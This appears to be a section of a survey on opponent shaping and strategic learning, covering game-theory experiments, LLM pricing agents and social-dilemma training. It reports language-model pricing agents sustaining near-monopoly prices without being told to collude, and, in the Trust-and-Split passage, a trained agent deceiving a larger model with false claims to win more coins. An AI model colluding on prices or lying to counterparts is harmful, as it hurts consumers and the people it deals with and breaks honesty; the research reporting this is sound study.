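In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. The shaper always drove straight, and its opponent learned to swerve. In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hunting hare, but the shaper led its partner to the better equilibrium, where both hunt stag. Shaping can therefore also solve a coordination problem without exploiting anyone.

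The shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma is too high to come from extortion. A player who responds well to extortion never earns less than it would from mutual defection, but training left the naive agent with a policy that earned 0.10 when defecting would have earned at least 1. One likely reason is that a policy that almost always cooperates rarely tries defection, so its sampled gradients contain little evidence that defecting would earn more. The shaper probably exploited this weakness of PPO as well as the naive agent's failure to anticipate the shaper.

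The result held for opponents that started out cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving one agent the extra history without the longer episode did not produce shaping. But Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and agents that can talk may influence each other very differently from agents that exchange single tokens.

### Update rules discovered by search

In all the experiments above, researchers wrote the update rules themselves. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to compute the updates. After each match, the network takes in what the agent saw and did, and outputs a change to the agent's probability of each action in each situation. The researchers trained it to raise the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches, against copies of itself, naive learners and two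 simple fixed strategies. Once trained, the method, called DUOS, does not need access to its opponent's policy, parameters or payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS exploited naive learners. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To test whether DUOS's final policy alone could explain this, Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with DUOS fixed to that policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time, which is good evidence of shaping.

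Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8% by the end. Agents from different training runs cooperated similarly, unlike the pricing programs, whose high prices collapsed when researchers changed their partners. But this cooperation is weaker evidence about self-interest, because when DUOS trained against its own copies, each copy received credit for the average of both payoffs, which rewarded cooperation directly.

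Lee and colleagues ran tournaments in five games, and DUOS had the highest average score of the four methods that played in all of them. In Chicken, M-FOS and its successor SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, did not swerve. DUOS did not swerve either, so most games among these three methods, which all try to shape their opponents' learning, ended in a crash.

### Beyond games with two actions

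Nearly all this evidence comes from games with two actions per round. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, whereas naive learners ignored colour. When the LOLA agents had to infer their opponent's parameters from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, only slightly better than if they had ignored colour.

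DUOS did not shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations to adjust the agent's learning separately in each, so Lee and colleagues used a rule that could only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step. The rule found by the search barely changed that step, and the agent learned like a naive learner.

The most encouraging results come from COALA-PG. Meulemans and colleagues tested it in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game in which independent learners had earned nothing. Its agents earned more than those trained with earlier model-free methods, divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less often. But having only two players removes one of the main obstacles to reciprocity in the original game, because an agent always knows who is free-riding and can freeze that player for a while without punishing anyone else. The naive agents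 also could not start from scratch, because they would have learned too slowly.

Weis and colleagues tested their simpler method only in the prisoner's dilemma. In a larger game, it may be harder to find a substitute for their random opponents than for their learning rule. A prisoner's dilemma strategy made of five random probabilities quite often rewards cooperation, so an agent gains by checking whether its opponent does. In the river-cleaning game, a network with random weights would almost never clean in return for another agent's cleaning. A learner facing a pool of such networks would have little reason to find out which one it was playing, so a developer would have to find opponents worth adapting to.

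## Language models and strategic play

A large language model can learn about strategy without facing an opponent, from the many things people have written about bargaining, bluffing and price wars. Most of its training minimises one fixed loss, the error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Developers then adjust the model with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Neither stage requires a rival that adapts to the model, so ChatGPT is a natural illustration for Daskalakis's first caveat in 2023.

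Early evidence about ChatGPT gave the caveat some support. According to a commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, ChatGPT answers correctly when asked about the prisoner's dilemma by name, but may not when the same problem is unlabelled.

Slides by Sarangi describe a test of ChatGPT on the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers each claim between 180 and 300 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, then adds a bonus R for the lower claimant and subtracts R from the other. Each traveller gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so in the only equilibrium both claim 180. People find this equilibrium when R is 180 but not when R is 5. ChatGPT did not find it in either case, and the size of R did not affect its answers.

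A traveller who misses the equilibrium by claiming 300 against a claim of 180 loses only 5 when R is 5, but 180 when R is 180. ChatGPT's failure to adjust to R is therefore better evidence that it wasn't reasoning about the game than its failure to play the equilibrium.

### Imitation, reasoning and reinforcement

Strategic behaviour in a language model can come from three sources, which may also combine:

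- **Imitation:** the model recognises a situation and reproduces a strategy from its training text, such as tit-for-tat.
- **Reasoning during play:** the model works out a move from the payoffs and the history, usually in writing.
- **Reinforcement learning in games:** training changes the model's weights to make actions that earned high payoffs more likely.

Unfamiliar payoffs help distinguish imitation from reasoning. Suppose a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is changed to add two years to the sentence of anyone who confesses, so that denying the crime is the best response whatever the other suspect does. A model that still confesses is probably repeating the textbook answer.

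Relabelling the actions as A and B removes another cue, although a model may still recognise the payoff table. Researchers can also have the model choose a move without writing out its reasoning. If it then plays worse, the written reasoning probably helped. If it plays equally well, the strategy may come from imitation or earlier reinforcement, or the model may be reasoning without writing it down. Researchers can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing the same model before and after that stage of training.

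### Strategies written on request

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for repeated games in plain language and then turn them into code. Each prompt specified either a collective or a selfish attitude, using several synonyms for each. The models produced 9,216 strategies.

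In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common pot, which doubles and is then shared equally. Everyone earns 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its unit in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see how many others contributed in the last round, but not who they were.

The collective prompts produced reciprocal strategies. In groups of four, the strategies from Claude and GPT were on average closest to the rule of cooperating if at least one opponent had just cooperated, while Gemini's were closest to requiring all three to have done so. Across all possible histories of opponents' moves, Claude's strategies cooperated 68% of the time with collective prompts and 8% with selfish ones.

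Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In the table, 0% is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

| Game | What cooperation means | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | Contributing to the pot | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | Helping to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
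| **Common pool** | Harvesting a resource with restraint | 91% | 15% |

In every game, selfish prompts took over in the larger groups. They spread through selection among users' choices rather than gradient descent, but as in the river-cleaning game, a player cannot punish only the free-riders.

The games are also well known, and the models ran at low reasoning effort to save money. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce reciprocal strategies, but not whether they copied those strategies or worked them out.

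### Lessons placed in the prompt

Text that a model reads just before playing can also change its strategy. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested groups of four different models in a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played a "curriculum" of simpler games, starting with three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the results, which the researchers added to the next prompt.

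The average payoff was 211.7 tokens without the curriculum and 153.6 with it, a fall of 27.4%. The models' weights never changed, so this fall is not evidence about gradient descent.

The content of the lessons seems to have caused the fall. Groups that played the same sequence of games but received only bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, averaged 251.1. Under the full curriculum, 62% of reasoning samples showed what Madmoun and Lahlou call "learned pessimism", compared with fewer than 5% under bland advice. Defection had been the sensible choice in the short games, and the models applied this conclusion to a longer game where cooperation could be the better choice.

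In a stag hunt, groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, but cooperated 48.3% of the time when each model could send one word. In a public goods game with punishment, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because other players exploited and punished those who signalled cooperation.

### Language models that set prices

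Pricing gives models more to reason about than a choice between cooperating and defecting. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods, one for each firm in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. Each copy saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. The prompt set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion.

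A prompt that stressed profit led to joint profits close to the monopoly level. A prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Fish and colleagues began these runs in December 2023, so a model from the year of the lectures could already sustain high prices without training in the market. When they repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

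To test whether the written plans affected the prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price by an average of 0.039, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by an average of 0.038. Removing the old notes may account for part of each change, but it cannot explain why the changes went in opposite directions. The plans therefore seem to influence the prices.

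The models also punished price cuts, but only mildly on average. With the profit prompt, a model responded to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next period, and the effect then faded by about half each period. Against such a response, the cut from 1.78 to 1.62 in the Q-learning example would still be profitable, gaining 0.032 immediately and losing only about 0.017 later, unless the models react more strongly to large cuts than their average response suggests. High prices may therefore depend more on the price wars the models predict than on the punishments they carry out.

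Another test gives some reason to doubt that the models were calculating the value of restraint. Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit. This should make a price war less of a threat, because the lost profit comes later. Yet the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often. This looks more like word association than calculation. But the prompt gave no discount rate, and a slight preference for early profit would hardly change the best strategy.

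*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that model-run firms selling several products divided the market between them instead of just keeping prices high.

### The information a pricing model receives

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. They first paired seven ordinary learning algorithms with one another. One of these, UCB, favours prices it has tried less often. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods.

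In the same market, language models' pricing depended on how the researchers deployed them. Models that set a new price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices well above cost. Models that chose a distribution of prices every 25 or 50 periods, using summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive price.

The information given to the models affected prices more than the form of their answers. In a market with differentiated products, prices stayed high when a model chose a distribution of prices instead of a single one. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history reduced prices more than any other single change. When the models saw full histories and the rival's prices, 96–99% of their written plans discussed the opponent, compared with 3–6% when they saw only summaries without the rival's prices. This difference is consistent with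 the change in prices, though written plans may not reveal the actual cause of a decision.

The models charged high prices but could still be exploited. An algorithm called coin betting, which could calculate what every possible price would have earned, stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the two firms' profits over 300 periods. A language model that updated every 25 periods did better against four slower learners, earning 71–72% of the profits over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them before they had settled.

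None of these pricing experiments can show where the behaviour came from. GPT-4's training text may have included economics papers on collusion, even the study whose market Fish and colleagues used. Developers publish little about their commercial models' training data, and researchers cannot reliably attribute an answer to particular documents. Developers may also have trained these models on strategic tasks without disclosing it, so a commercial model's success is uncertain evidence about standard training. Experiments that retrain open models offer a cleaner test because the researchers control the extra training.

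### Learning from wins and losses in hidden-role games

Hidden-role games require players to lie, detect lies and influence votes. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the rest try to identify them through discussion. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on several of these games. In the first experiment, the model being trained controlled one player and fixed language models controlled the others. Its only reward was 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

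The training produced no reliable improvement. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, where players vote on teams for missions that hidden traitors want to sabotage, the average reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler, another game with formal votes, had the best final result, at about 0.63.

More specific rewards worked better. When the researchers rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for identifying hidden teams in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its accuracy at naming the wolves rose from 46% to 65%. The gains were larger later in the game, when players had left more evidence, which suggests that the model had learned to use that evidence and not just to answer in the right format.

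The win-or-lose reward probably caused trouble because one result at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which remarks helped. Premise 1 cannot explain the trouble, because the opponents here were fixed. Such a reward can be enough in some games, since the Generals.io program learned from wins and losses alone. The evidence from hidden-role games is also preliminary, and Zhang and colleagues mark one of their training curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

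### What ordinary reinforcement learning does in social dilemmas

When both players learn, standard training pushes language models towards the same result as small networks. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play on three social dilemmas. The training was standard, with each agent maximising only its own reward. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each action by comparing its return with the average from similar games.

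One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B and no mention of the game's name. Every model's average reward started above the level for mutual defection, then fell towards it. A player that chose at random would typically also score above mutual defection, so the starting level doesn't prove that the models had cooperative habits. The game and the labels stayed the same, so the fall was an effect of the training.

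The researchers also designed Trust-and-Split, a game that requires negotiation. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand determines who values the coins more. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players split the coins in proportion to their requests.

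If both players ask for all ten coins, they get five each. Those five are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more takes all ten, the average is 50. Each player is equally likely to have the winning hand, so both would gain from this arrangement over many rounds. But in any single round, asking for all ten is the best choice whatever the other player does.

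Ordinary training led the agents to describe their hands honestly and then ask for every coin. They had little reason to lie, because the other agent would ask for everything anyway.

One agent trained against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and so it should get more coins. The larger model accepted this. Standard training can therefore teach a language model to manipulate an opponent, provided that the opponent is fixed and easily deceived.

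### Adding reciprocity to the update

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment to make the agents cooperate without leaving them defenceless. An action's advantage is how much better its return is than expected. Ordinary policy gradients make an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

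Here A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly.

Suppose an agent gives away some coins, an action with an advantage of −0.5 for itself and +1 for the other agent. With β set to 1 and no discounting, if the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is 1.5 and training encourages the gift. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.5 and training discourages it. The update itself therefore favours helping a partner when things have been going well for the agent and withholding help when they have not.

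The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen-2.5 with seven billion parameters.

| How the agent trained | With its own kind | Against an agent with ordinary training | That opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Both agents' rewards added together** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

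Adding the agents' rewards together produced the best cooperation but left agents easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less but were much harder to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 2.96 per round with one another, close to the 3 they would have earned by always cooperating. Agents trained without the added term averaged 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

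Piche and colleagues used earlier versions of each agent as training opponents, but this did not produce cooperation without the added term. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation by using varied opponents, but some of those opponents strongly rewarded it. Earlier versions of a greedy agent may give a learner much less reason to cooperate.

A new agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. The frozen agent already reciprocated, so greedy play no longer earned more reward.

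Advantage Alignment is not yet a reliable remedy. Two of its eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to use it on another model, Olmo 3, failed and produced malformed text. It also requires the other agent's advantages during training. A single developer can supply these when it trains both agents, but competing companies would have to share information about their rewards or find a way to estimate it.
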